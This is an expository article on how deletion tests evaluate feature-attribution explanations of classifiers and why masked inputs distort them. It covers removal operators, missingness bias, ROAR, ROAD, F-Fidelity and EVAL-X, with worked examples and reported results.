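# Training classifiers on randomly masked inputs to make deletion tests of explanations valid

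## Deletion tests and why masked inputs can mislead them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as sentences or photographs, into categories. Most modern classifiers of text and images are neural networks, and nobody can tell why a network made a prediction just by looking at the millions of numbers inside it. Researchers have therefore developed methods that score each feature of the input (each word, pixel or image patch) by how much it mattered to a single prediction. A set of these scores is called an *attribution*. Different methods often produce different attributions for the same prediction, so users need a way to tell good attributions from bad ones.

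A popular check is the *deletion test*, which removes the features with the highest scores and measures the change in the model's output. If the attribution was right, the model's confidence should fall quickly. But confidence may also fall because the input no longer resembles the training data, which ordinarily contain no photographs with black squares and few sentences with missing words. One remedy is *masked training*, which adds inputs with randomly removed features to the training data so that the test inputs are no longer unusual for the model.

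### Scoring a deletion test

In an example with invented numbers, a classifier gives the film review "slow start but a truly superb ending" a 0.95 probability of being positive. One attribution method ranks "superb", "truly" and "ending" highest, in that order. Deleting "superb" lowers the probability to 0.60, deleting "truly" as well lowers it to 0.40, and deleting "ending" too lowers it to 0.35. A second method ranks "a", "but" and "start" highest, and the probability stays above 0.90 as those three words are deleted. A tester would conclude that the first attribution is more *faithful*, meaning that it more accurately reflects what the model used.

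DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, proposed two scores for this. Write f(x) for the probability that the model gives to the class it originally predicted, and r for the words that the attribution marks as important. Then:

- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)
- sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

If r is "truly superb", comprehensiveness in the example is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. Higher is better, because removing important words should lower the model's confidence. A negative value would mean that the model became more confident without the words in r. To measure sufficiency, the tester keeps only "truly superb" and deletes the rest. If the model still gives 0.90, sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, and lower is better. In a review that contains both "superb" and "wonderful", an attribution that marks only "superb" may do well on sufficiency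 but badly on comprehensiveness, because "wonderful" still supports the prediction after "superb" is deleted.

Both scores depend on how many words count as important. DeYoung and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. Averaging comprehensiveness over the three deletions in the example gives (0.35 + 0.55 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.50. DeYoung and colleagues also score random orderings for comparison. On film reviews, LIME, a method that estimates scores by querying the model on many partly deleted copies of an input, reached a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.058 for random scores. Its sufficiency was 0.093, against 0.330. LIME does well on both measures, but the test somewhat favors it because LIME also uses deletion to produce its scores. Any distortion that deletion causes therefore affects both the scores and their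 evaluation.

### Removal operators

So far the example has treated deletion as simple. It isn't, because most models need a value for every feature. As Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, point out, the tester cannot just deny the model access to one of them. Something has to stand in for the missing feature, and the rule that supplies it is the *removal operator*. For images the common choices are these:

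- Set the removed pixels to zero, which usually means black.
- Fill the gap with a fixed neutral value, such as grey or the average colour of the dataset.
- Extend the values of neighbouring pixels into the gap.
- Blur the region, although large smooth objects such as mountains survive blurring.
- Have a generative model paint in plausible content.
- Average the model's predictions over many possible fillings, a procedure known as marginalizing.
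- Drop the patch altogether, which is possible with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a collection of separate patches.

Text has its own versions:

- Cut the word out and close up the sentence.
- Put a mask token, a placeholder symbol, in its place.
- Replace the numbers that represent the word inside the model with zeros.
- Leave the word where it is but block attention to it, so that no other position in the text can draw on it.

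The choice of operator matters a good deal. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) deleted the same random words with each text operator, and with marginalizing, and compared the accuracy of two standard language models, BERT and RoBERTa. Blocked attention and the mask token reduced accuracy the least. On one sentiment dataset, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zeroed words than with the mask token. The operator must have caused this gap, since the deleted words were identical.

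The ranking of attribution methods also changes with the operator. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found this in deletion tests of more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, compared three operators across six kinds of feature in images, audio and recordings of brain activity. The first operator set features to zero, the second interpolated from neighbouring values, and the third inserted values calculated to increase the model's error. No attribution method ranked first under all three operators in any of the six settings.

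Part of this dependence arises because different deletion operators measure different quantities, not because the inputs are strange. Picard and colleagues show this for a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its features. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, so the best deletion order follows that product. Adding random noise to the feature changes the output by the weight times the noise, so the best order follows the weights alone. Different attributions can therefore be optimal under the two operators, and masked training could not make the operators agree.

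### The out-of-distribution objection

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, set out the objection to deletion tests that masked training is meant to address. Machine learning normally assumes that the data a model receives in use resemble its training data. A half-deleted photograph breaks that assumption because it is an *out-of-distribution input*, of a kind absent from the training data. If accuracy then falls, the tester cannot tell whether the model lost evidence it needed or the input was just unfamiliar.

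Judging by their results, the second effect can be very large. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, fell from 76.68% on intact images to 0.5% on these. New networks of the same design that they trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels evidently still held most of the evidence needed to name the object, so lost evidence alone cannot explain the original network's drop in accuracy. The comparison doesn't divide the 76-point fall exactly between the two causes, since a new network may learn to use evidence that the old one ignored.

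Hooker and colleagues also checked the problem on artificial data, where they knew in advance which features were informative. Each input had 16 features, and only four carried information about the label. They fitted a linear model and deleted features in the worst possible order, uninformative ones first. The model's accuracy fell quickly, as if the informative features had been deleted first. When they refitted the model after each round of deletion, accuracy did not fall until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

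In this example, all 16 features share a common source of noise, so a linear model can use the uninformative features to cancel noise in the informative ones. Deleting the uninformative features then hurts the model, even though they are useless as evidence about the label. Hooker and colleagues treat the original model's drop in performance as an error in the test, but some of it may reflect *reliance*, which is how much that particular trained model's output depends on a feature.

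Picard and colleagues looked for a better removal operator among those in common use. They found that operators that erased more information also pushed images further from the network's training data, and none did well on both counts.

Another option is to keep the operator and add a control. *ICE* (2026), a framework for testing explanations of language models, notes that deletion can degrade any prediction, even one that never depended on the highlighted words. It therefore compares each deletion with random deletions of the same size, so that the artefacts should cancel. This is a sensible precaution that will expose a test that has stopped working, but it won't necessarily repair the test.

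In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) removed patches from breast MRI scans in steps of 5% and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence, where lower is better. With blacked-out patches, every attribution method scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random order scored 0.355. When they blocked attention to the patches instead, random order scored 0.512 and the two best methods scored 0.336. So the attributions contained information about what the model used, and the black patches had hidden it. Comparing each method with random order would have revealed the failure under black masking but could not have corrected it, because the scores barely differed. The classifier was right on only 57% of 116 test scans, so the exact figures may not carry over to stronger models.

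### Missingness bias

Masking often skews a model's predictions towards particular classes. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) used the term *missingness bias* for the systematic shift in predictions that the removal operator itself causes. When they blacked out random patches of ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". It classified a picture of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, which the black squares resemble. Predictions changed rapidly even when the least relevant patches were removed first.

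This left the deletion test unable to distinguish a ResNet's own attributions from random scores. Jain and colleagues compared LIME attributions for the ResNet, for a second ResNet trained from a different random start, and for a vision transformer, along with random scores. Blackening patches according to each of the four sets of scores flipped the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate. When they repeated the test on the vision transformer, dropping patches instead of blackening them, the transformer's own attributions flipped its predictions at a higher rate than the others.

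The usual measure of missingness bias compares how often the model predicts each class with and without masking. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, write it as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of frequencies departs from another:

missingness bias = Σ p(c) · ln( p(c) / q(c) )

Here p(c) is the share of masked inputs that the model assigns to class c, q(c) is the share of clean inputs that it assigns to c, and the sum runs over all classes. The masked inputs come from removing each feature independently with a fixed probability.

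Suppose a model labels 50 of 100 clean brain scans "tumor" and 50 "healthy". After masking, it labels 20 "tumor" and 80 "healthy". The "tumor" term is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.183 and the "healthy" term is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.376, so the bias is about 0.19. The bias would be zero if masking left the label frequencies unchanged, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if the model labeled every masked scan "healthy".

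Changes in opposite directions cancel out in this measure. If masking turned 20 "tumor" predictions into "healthy" and 20 "healthy" ones into "tumor", the bias would be zero although 40 predictions had changed. A shift in class frequencies also does not by itself prove that the model is wrong, because random masking will sometimes cover the tumor, and "healthy" is then a reasonable answer for what remains.

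Sridhar and colleagues give an example that avoids this last difficulty. A vision transformer correctly labeled an intact brain scan "tumor", but its prediction changed to "healthy" when they set patches irrelevant to the diagnosis to zero and left the tumor visible. Across the wider set of scans, predictions still drifted towards "healthy" even when they left the central patches intact, where a tumor is most likely to be.

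A bad attribution that gives those irrelevant patches the highest scores would easily pass a deletion test, since the model stops predicting "tumor" once they are gone. The model's output does depend on the patches in a narrow sense, but the test is measuring a reaction to black squares. That reaction may owe more to the model's random initialization than to anything it learned from data, as Hase and colleagues stress about inputs absent from training.

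### Where training can enter

One way to deal with unfamiliar inputs is to make them look ordinary. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this without any training on masks, by filling the masked regions with content from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Masked training instead changes the classifier or something attached to it, depending on the method.

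A developer can include masked inputs when training the *task model*, the model whose predictions people want explained. Hase and colleagues do this for text classifiers. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger case, Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. Steerling-8B is trained to reconstruct random words hidden behind a mask token. It therefore learns to treat a masked position as meaning roughly "no information here", and masked inputs are in-distribution by design. An advantage of this approach is that the tested model is the same as the deployed model, but the developer has to choose it before deployment.

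A tester can leave an already trained task model unchanged and train a *surrogate*, a separate or further-trained model that replaces it in the test. The networks that Hooker and colleagues retrained on damaged images are surrogates. A surrogate handles masked inputs better, but the deletion test then measures how much the surrogate relies on each feature, which may differ from how much the task model does.

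Another option is to freeze the whole network and correct only its class scores, as Sridhar and colleagues do with a small linear adjustment. This takes little computation and requires no access to the model's internals. The adjustment can undo a general bias towards "healthy", but it cannot recover evidence of a tumor that is missing from the frozen network's class scores.

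## Retraining on masked data: ROAR and F-Fidelity

A tester can train a surrogate on images that lack the pixels an attribution method ranked highest, or on randomly masked images. The first option makes the training data match the test inputs closely, but every attribution method then needs its own surrogate, and the masks may reveal the class. With random masks, one surrogate works for all methods, and the masks reveal nothing about the class because they don't depend on the image. But the training data match the test inputs less closely, since random masks leave scattered gaps, while masking the pixels that a good attribution ranks highest may remove a whole object.

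ROAR, the best-known retraining test, uses masks chosen by the explanation. F-Fidelity, a later method, uses random ones, partly in response to ROAR's faults.

### How ROAR works

The retrained networks of Hooker and colleagues belonged to a benchmark called ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain. For a single attribution method, the procedure is:

1. Train a classifier on intact images and compute an attribution for every image, in the training set as well as the test set.
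2. Rank the pixels of each image by their scores.
3. Replace the top 10% of pixels in every image with the average colour, and make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
4. Train a new network from random starting weights on each damaged training set, and measure its accuracy on the equally damaged test set. Do this five times per removal level and average the results.
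5. Compare the accuracy with that of other attribution methods at the same level. Lower is better, because the missing pixels must have held more of the evidence.

Hooker and colleagues ran this for 18 attribution methods on ImageNet and on datasets of food and bird photographs. With five removal levels and five repeats, they trained 450 networks per dataset. They also included two controls that don't use the model, a random ranking and a simple edge detector.

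ROAR was first validated on artificial data with 16 features. Retraining revealed that the worst possible ranking of the features was wrong, while an ordinary deletion test did not.

Three popular methods did badly on photographs. The plain gradient measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. Integrated gradients adds up such gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network. All three seemed to work without retraining, because removing their top-ranked pixels quickly lowered accuracy. But with retraining, they did worse than the random ranking on every dataset once at least 30% of the pixels were removed. At 90% removal on ImageNet, the retrained networks reached 63.53% accuracy after random removal and between 66.75% and 70.38% after removal by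 these methods.

SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions of 15 noisy copies of the image, did no better. Its variants SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy attributions before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better. Applied to plain gradients, they brought ImageNet accuracy at 90% removal down to 11.09% and 10.41%, respectively.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they test a different network from the one they explained. They argue that if accuracy falls, the missing pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. This is plausible but not certain, since a new network can use evidence that the original ignored.

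### Separate networks and redundant features

Training a network for each attribution method takes a lot of computing time. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) timed ROAR on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 100,000 training images. Comparing just two methods took 7,378 seconds, including about 1,370 to compute attributions for the training images. The scores are also harder to compare than they look, because each method is scored on a different network, trained on different data.

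A more basic problem is that ROAR can give a faithful attribution a poor score when features are redundant. Suppose each X-ray in a dataset shows its hospital's tag in both a left and a right corner, the tag predicts the diagnosis, and the original model uses only the left copy. A faithful attribution ranks the left copy first. When ROAR deletes that copy and retrains, the new network learns to use the right one and accuracy doesn't change, so the attribution scores no better than one that highlighted blank film.

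To address this, Hooker and colleagues suggest looking for a sharp drop at a higher removal level, where the last redundant copy disappears. This works if the attribution also ranks the right tag fairly high, but a faithful attribution need not do so, because the original model does not use that tag. Recursive ROAR, a later variant for text, instead removes words in rounds and recomputes the attributions on each retrained model.

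### Mask leakage

A retrained network can also learn from the shape or position of the masked region. For example, if the class is whether an object is on the left or right of the picture, a good attribution marks the object, and ROAR covers it with a flat patch of colour. The retrained network can then classify every picture correctly by finding the patch, so the good attribution gets the worst possible score.

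This example comes from Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution*, who call the effect class information leakage (*mask leakage* here). They analyse it with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A tells one about B. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after the tester has removed and filled in the pixels. Then:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

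The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The tester wants to know only I(x′; C | M), the information about the class in the surviving pixel values. I(C; M) is the information about the class in the mask, and I(C; M | x′) is what the mask adds to the information already in the filled-in image. If the filling is a fixed colour, the image reveals the mask, so this last term is zero and the left side includes all of the mask's information about the class. In the left-or-right task, with both classes equally common, I(C; M) is one bit, so the mask alone determines the class.

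Rong and colleagues then measured the leak on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on the black-and-white masks alone. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one trained on the full images. They also confirmed that when pixels were filled with a fixed colour, a small network could distinguish them from original pixels with almost no errors.

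The leak helps explain why ROAR's ranking of attribution methods depends so much on the order of removal. A tester can remove the most important pixels first, in which case a good attribution should make accuracy fall quickly, or the least important first, in which case accuracy should stay high. Among four versions of integrated gradients, the SmoothGrad version ranked last with one order and first with the other. Across eight attribution methods, the correlation between the two rankings was close to zero.

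To hide the mask, Rong and colleagues filled each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. Direct neighbours had a weight of 1/6 each and diagonal ones 1/12. The correlation between the rankings from removing the most important pixels first and the least important first rose to 0.59. Retraining now made little difference, as rankings with and without it correlated at 0.86 for the first order and 0.95 for the second, so they dropped it. The resulting test, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), took 42 seconds per attribution method, compared with 5,986 for ROAR.

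Agreement between the two orders is encouraging but doesn't prove that either ranking is right. Rong and colleagues note that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since an attribution can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than at finding the most important ones.

### The bias towards blurry masks

The shape of a mask can change ROAR's results even when the mask contains no information about the class. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2026) ran ROAR on photographs of 200 bird species, using random masks that removed either scattered pixels or a single rectangle of the same total area. At 90% removal, retrained accuracy was 61.95% with scattered pixels and 5.33% with the rectangle. A network can reconstruct much of a bird from the scattered pixels that remain, but not from the narrow border left around the rectangle. By ROAR's standard, the rectangle was an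 excellent explanation, even though neither mask contained any information about a model.

Song and colleagues suspected that blurrier attributions would therefore score better. They smoothed the maps of several attribution methods and simple baselines, on three datasets and at three removal levels. A Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that spreads the highest local value improved it in 74. ROAD scores improved in 78 comparisons with the blur and 76 with the filter. Many of the individual differences were small.

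Their argument rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot add information to it. A blur filter that sees only the attribution map therefore cannot make the map more informative about the model. This is correct, but a better score after blurring isn't necessarily an error, because averaging neighbouring scores in a noisy map can rank the pixels better without adding information. The random rectangle is stronger evidence of bias because it had no information to begin with.

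They also give a counterexample with two features, each an independent coin flip, where the label equals feature 1. One model relies on feature 1, and another, badly trained model relies on feature 2. A faithful attribution for the bad model marks feature 2 as important. ROAR deletes that feature and trains a new network, which predicts perfectly from feature 1, so the attribution scores badly. A rule that always marks feature 1 gets the best possible score, because a network retrained without that feature is right only 50% of the time.

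The bias may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well. Hooker and colleagues observed that both seemed to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed pixels spread more widely over the image.

### The sign issue

Many attribution methods give negative scores to features that count against the predicted class. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so it removes strongly negative features last. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) call the resulting distortion the *sign issue* in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*.

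In an invented set of animal photographs, 70 photographs of zebras and 30 of tigers show stripes. In a zebra photograph, the stripes are the main evidence for "zebra", so they get a high positive score and ROAR removes them. In a tiger photograph, the stripes are better evidence for "zebra" than for "tiger", so they get a negative score and stay. After the removal, every photograph that still shows stripes is of a tiger, so the probability of a tiger given stripes has risen from 0.3 to 1. The retrained network easily learns that stripes mean tiger, and its accuracy stays high even though the attributions described the original model correctly.

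A pixel can have a negative attribution score even if it raises the correct class's raw score. Classifiers usually compute a raw score for each class and convert these into probabilities that sum to one. Suppose that without stripes, "tiger" and "zebra" both have a raw score of 0, and so a probability of 0.5. If stripes add 1 to "tiger" and 2 to "zebra", the probability of "tiger" falls to e/(e + e²), or about 0.27. Negative attribution scores on the animal itself are therefore not necessarily mistakes.

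The obvious fix is to rank features by the absolute value of their scores. In an illustration with integrated gradients, Cai and colleagues report that this brought retrained accuracy 6% below that of random removal. Hooker and colleagues had already found that squaring the scores, which gives the same ranking, improved all three of their basic methods and made them slightly better than random. The sign issue therefore probably explains why those methods did worse than random, but not why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat random by a much larger margin.

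Another repair is to keep the highest-ranked features and remove the rest before retraining, so that higher accuracy is better. Cai and colleagues tried both versions on a small network that reads handwritten digits, removing 90% of the pixels each time. When they removed the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest, the retrained network reached 97.02% accuracy, a very poor ROAR score compared with 78.62% after random removal. When they kept the top tenth instead, it reached 98.99%, the best result of any method they tried.

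Hooker and colleagues' results for bird photographs show the same pattern. They ranked pixels using SmoothGrad applied to plain gradients, then retrained networks on a tenth of the pixels. Accuracy was 64.64% with the highest-ranked tenth and 65.02% with the lowest-ranked tenth, compared with about 38% with a random tenth and 66.65% on intact images. Both ends of the ranking evidently held strong evidence about the class, as the sign issue predicts. But mask leakage could produce the same result if both sets of pixels trace the bird's outline.

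The same doubt applies to fixing the test by keeping features, since the explanation still chooses the masks. Cai and colleagues also judge this fix partly by whether integrated gradients ranks first, as the theory behind it predicts, which assumes some of what the test was meant to find out. For practical use they propose KAFT-C, which keeps the top features and retrains only the network's output layer.

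### How F-Fidelity works

F-Fidelity avoids explanation-chosen masks during training. Zheng and colleagues copy the task model and fine-tune the copy, which means that they continue its training, on inputs with random features set to zero. The training loss is:

L = E[ ℓ( f(x − m ⊙ x), y ) ]

Here ℓ is the usual classification loss, y is the correct label, and m is a random mask of zeros and ones with at most βn ones, where n is the number of features. The symbol ⊙ means feature-by-feature multiplication, so subtracting m ⊙ x from x sets the chosen features to zero. The default β is 0.1, so the copy learns to handle inputs with up to a tenth of their features missing. Since m doesn't depend on the class, the network can't learn to predict the class from the mask's shape.

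The test itself must then stay within what the copy has seen. If an explanation marks s features, F-Fidelity does not remove all of them. It removes a random selection, and the number removed is:

min(αs, βn)

The default α is 0.5, so the test removes half of the marked features or a tenth of the whole input, whichever is smaller. It repeats the draw 50 times and averages the results. The score is the copy's accuracy on intact inputs minus its accuracy after removal, and a higher score is better.

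A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, so the cap is 102 pixels. It takes effect once the explanation covers more than a fifth of the image:

| Pixels marked (s) | Half of s | Pixels removed | Share of the explanation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 (10% of image) | 51 | 51 | 50% |
| 205 (20%) | 102 | 102 | 50% |
| 512 (50%) | 256 | 102 | 20% |
| 973 (95%) | 486 | 102 | 10% |

As the explanation grows beyond 20%, the number of pixels removed stays at 102, but they come from a larger pool that includes more and more unimportant ones, so the score should start to fall. Zheng and colleagues use this to estimate how many features matter. They prove that under ideal conditions, where features fall into tiers of equal importance and the ranking is correct, the score rises until s reaches the size of the top tier and falls once s is large enough. On coloured images of digits, where they controlled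 how much of the image the digit filled, the curves roughly matched this prediction but had smoother transitions.

The cap also changes the meaning of the companion score, which removes features from *outside* the explanation and corresponds to sufficiency. If the explanation covers 10% of a CIFAR image, 922 pixels lie outside it, and the test removes only 102 of them, so the copy is never tested on the explanation alone. A good score means only that small random gaps outside the explanation do little harm, which is much weaker than sufficiency in the usual sense.

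Fine-tuning clearly works as intended on images. Zheng and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-100, and its accuracy fell from 73.23% to 41.81% when they set a random tenth of the pixels to zero. The accuracy of the fine-tuned copy fell only from 73.10% to 72.97%. An explanation that marked pixels at random should get a removal score of zero, because random pixels explain nothing. At this level of removal, it would score about 0.31 on the original network and almost zero on the fine-tuned copy.

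F-Fidelity also takes less time than ROAR when there are several methods to compare. It took 4,026 seconds for the two methods on Tiny-ImageNet. Fine-tuning accounted for 2,925 of those seconds, and a tester would not have to repeat it for a third method. But the fine-tuning ran for 100 passes through the training data, as many as the original training. Zheng and colleagues also found that a larger β made the copy more robust but reduced its agreement with the original model's predictions.

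### Testing the tests with added noise

To test whether F-Fidelity ranks explanations correctly, Zheng and colleagues created explanations whose correct order they knew. They mixed random noise into the output of an established attribution method in proportions of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, which should make the six versions steadily worse. They scored each version at explanation sizes from 5% to 95% of the input and combined its scores into one number. They then computed the Spearman rank correlation between these numbers and the noise proportions. Removing the features that a noisier explanation marks as important should reduce accuracy less, so the ideal correlation is −1.

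They compared four tests. Fidelity is the ordinary deletion test, with the original model and full removal. ROAR retrains on explanation-chosen masks. R-Fidelity, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, removes a random part of the explanation but leaves the model as it is. F-Fidelity adds the fine-tuning and the cap. These are some of the correlations that Zheng and colleagues report for removing important features:

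| Explanation and data | Fidelity | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| LayerCAM, CIFAR-100 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| GradCAM, Tiny-ImageNet | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny-ImageNet | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

GradCAM scores regions of an image using the network's internal feature maps. On CIFAR-100 with GradCAM, Fidelity and ROAR ranked explanations in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order, rating noisier ones as better. For Fidelity, a likely reason is that noise breaks up a compact region into scattered black pixels, which sharply reduce the accuracy of a network that wasn't trained on such images. Zheng and colleagues attribute ROAR's result to leakage. A clean GradCAM mask shows the object's rough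 location and shape, and noise would destroy that clue and lower the retrained network's accuracy.

F-Fidelity was the only test with the right sign in this setting, but its correlation of −0.60 is far from a perfect −1. A ranking of the six explanations would give the same correlation if it put the cleanest version fourth instead of first and swapped the two noisiest. With LayerCAM, the result was only −0.26.

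In the other three settings, R-Fidelity reached −1.00 without fine-tuning, so removing only part of the explanation was enough. It was also enough for a vision transformer on both image datasets. On CIFAR-100 with GradCAM, partial removal improved the correlation from 0.81 to 0.20, and F-Fidelity improved it further to −0.60. This further improvement may not come from fine-tuning alone, because F-Fidelity also caps how much of the image is deleted. At an explanation size of 95%, for example, removing half of the explanation without a cap would delete 47.5% of the image, while F-Fidelity deletes 10%. Separating the two effects would require testing a version with the cap but no fine-tuning.

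Zheng and colleagues tested full removal with fine-tuning, which did better than ordinary Fidelity but worse than F-Fidelity, so fine-tuning helps when there is no partial removal. They ran this comparison only with SmoothGrad-Squared on CIFAR-100, where R-Fidelity was already perfect, so it can't show whether fine-tuning adds anything to partial removal. Apart from the GradCAM and LayerCAM results, the best evidence that F-Fidelity's additions matter comes from sensor data on mechanical faults. There, the test that removes *unimportant* features should give a correlation of +1, and F-Fidelity reached 0.86 compared with 0.53 for R-Fidelity.

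On a text sentiment dataset with a small recurrent network, ordinary Fidelity already ordered the explanations perfectly. Zeroing a random tenth of the words lowered the network's accuracy only from 82.45% to 79.82%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that simpler tests are preferable for models that tolerate deletion, and suggest first measuring accuracy under random masking to see whether a model does. This advice is sensible, but their text models were small, and Hase and colleagues measured large accuracy losses when they zeroed words in BERT. That suggests that a tester should run the check on each model and removal operator.

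### What a noise ordering can show

The noise experiment is useful for catching bad tests, since a test that ranks a noisy explanation above a clean one has a serious problem. Passing the experiment is weaker evidence that a test is good. The experiment assumes that the clean explanation is faithful. If it isn't, adding noise may not make it less faithful.

Hooker and colleagues used an edge detector as a control. It ignores the model, so its output does not explain the model's behaviour. But edges often carry information about the class, so removing random pixels in their place would probably have less effect. A test could then rank the six noisy versions perfectly while measuring only how informative the pixels are in general. Running the experiment on an edge detector, and on attributions computed for a different network, would show to what extent this happens.

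The experiment also compares six versions of one explanation that differ by large steps of noise. Users usually want to choose between different attribution methods, whose maps differ in sharpness, shape and sign, and these differences distorted ROAR. A test that handles noise well may therefore still favour blurry maps.

Zheng and colleagues made one comparison between methods, on Tiny-ImageNet. GradCAM had a removal score of 0.229 and a plain gradient map 0.202 (higher is better). When they removed pixels outside the explanation, the loss was 0.055 for GradCAM and 0.105 for the gradient map (lower is better). They consider this result expected because GradCAM's maps are more focused and less noisy. But a focused map can still be wrong about what the network used, and this comparison had no known correct answer to check against.

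## EVAL-X and what a classifier trained on random masks learns

F-Fidelity trains on random masks so that the shape of a mask cannot reveal the class. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) had earlier used random masks for the same reason in a test called EVAL-X. The tester trains a separate classifier, the *evaluator*, on inputs with randomly removed features, then gives it only the features that an explanation selected and measures how often it predicts the correct class.

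Like sufficiency, EVAL-X keeps the important features and removes the rest. But it measures the evaluator's accuracy on the true labels and doesn't use the task model's confidence, so the evaluator is a surrogate that need not resemble the task model.

### Explanations that encode the answer

Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X to detect a flaw in explanation methods that train two networks together. A selector picks a few features from the whole input, and a predictor predicts the class from those features alone. The pair is rewarded for correct predictions, which is intended to make the selector pick the features that hold the most evidence.

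The selector can instead work out the class and signal it to the predictor through its choice of features. L2X, a method of this kind, classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image. A pixel's value holds too little information for that, but the selector can reserve one of the image's 784 pixel positions for each of the ten digits, and the predictor can identify the digit from the position alone. Jethani and colleagues prove that one selected feature is enough to convey the label whenever the input fully determines it and there are at least as many features as classes.

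The code can also be subtler. In *Hide&Seek* (2026), a selector makes the intended selection but leaves out one feature whenever its value falls in a certain range, so the omission reveals roughly what the value was.

Joint training also tends to produce explanations that omit features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting deaths among patients with chest pain. Troponin is a blood marker of heart injury. When it is abnormal, a heart scan is informative, and when it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin value to select the right image, then leave troponin out of the explanation. The predictor loses nothing, because the choice of image reveals whether troponin was abnormal.

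ROAR cannot catch either fault, since a network retrained on the selected features can learn the same code as the predictor.

### How EVAL-X works

To train the evaluator, Jethani and colleagues keep each feature of each training example with probability 0.5, regardless of the input, and replace the rest with a mask value that never occurs in the data. The evaluator learns to give the true label as high a probability as possible. Since the masks carry no information about the class, it can't learn to predict the label from the pattern of masked features.

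They compared four methods on handwritten digits:

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Given only the pixels L2X selected, EVAL-X did about as well as guessing among ten digits. INVASE is another published method with joint training. Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X as a control, and REAL-X is their own method. REAL-X trains its predictor on random masks and trains its selector to choose pixels that help that predictor classify correctly. This is nearly the same thing that EVAL-X measures, so some of REAL-X's lead was to be expected.

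They also asked two radiologists to rank the four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the others ranged from 2.29 to 3.57. This is separate evidence that REAL-X selects medically useful regions, although a radiologist cannot tell whether a model used them.

### Why random masks lead to conditional probabilities

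A classifier that trains on random masks has a precise target, which Covert and colleagues derive in *Explaining by Removing*. Let S be the set of visible features, x_S their values, y the label and q(y | x_S) the probability that the classifier gives to y. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log q(y | x_S), averaged over inputs and masks. If the masks are independent of the inputs and labels, this average splits into one term per mask:

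L = Σ p(S) · E[ −log q(y | x_S) ]

Here p(S) is the probability of drawing the mask that leaves S visible, and the sum runs over all masks. Each term is a separate classification problem in which the visible features are always those in S.

Within one of these problems, consider all inputs that share the visible values x_S, and let p(y | x_S) be the share of them with label y. Their average loss is:

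−Σ p(y | x_S) · log q(y | x_S) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

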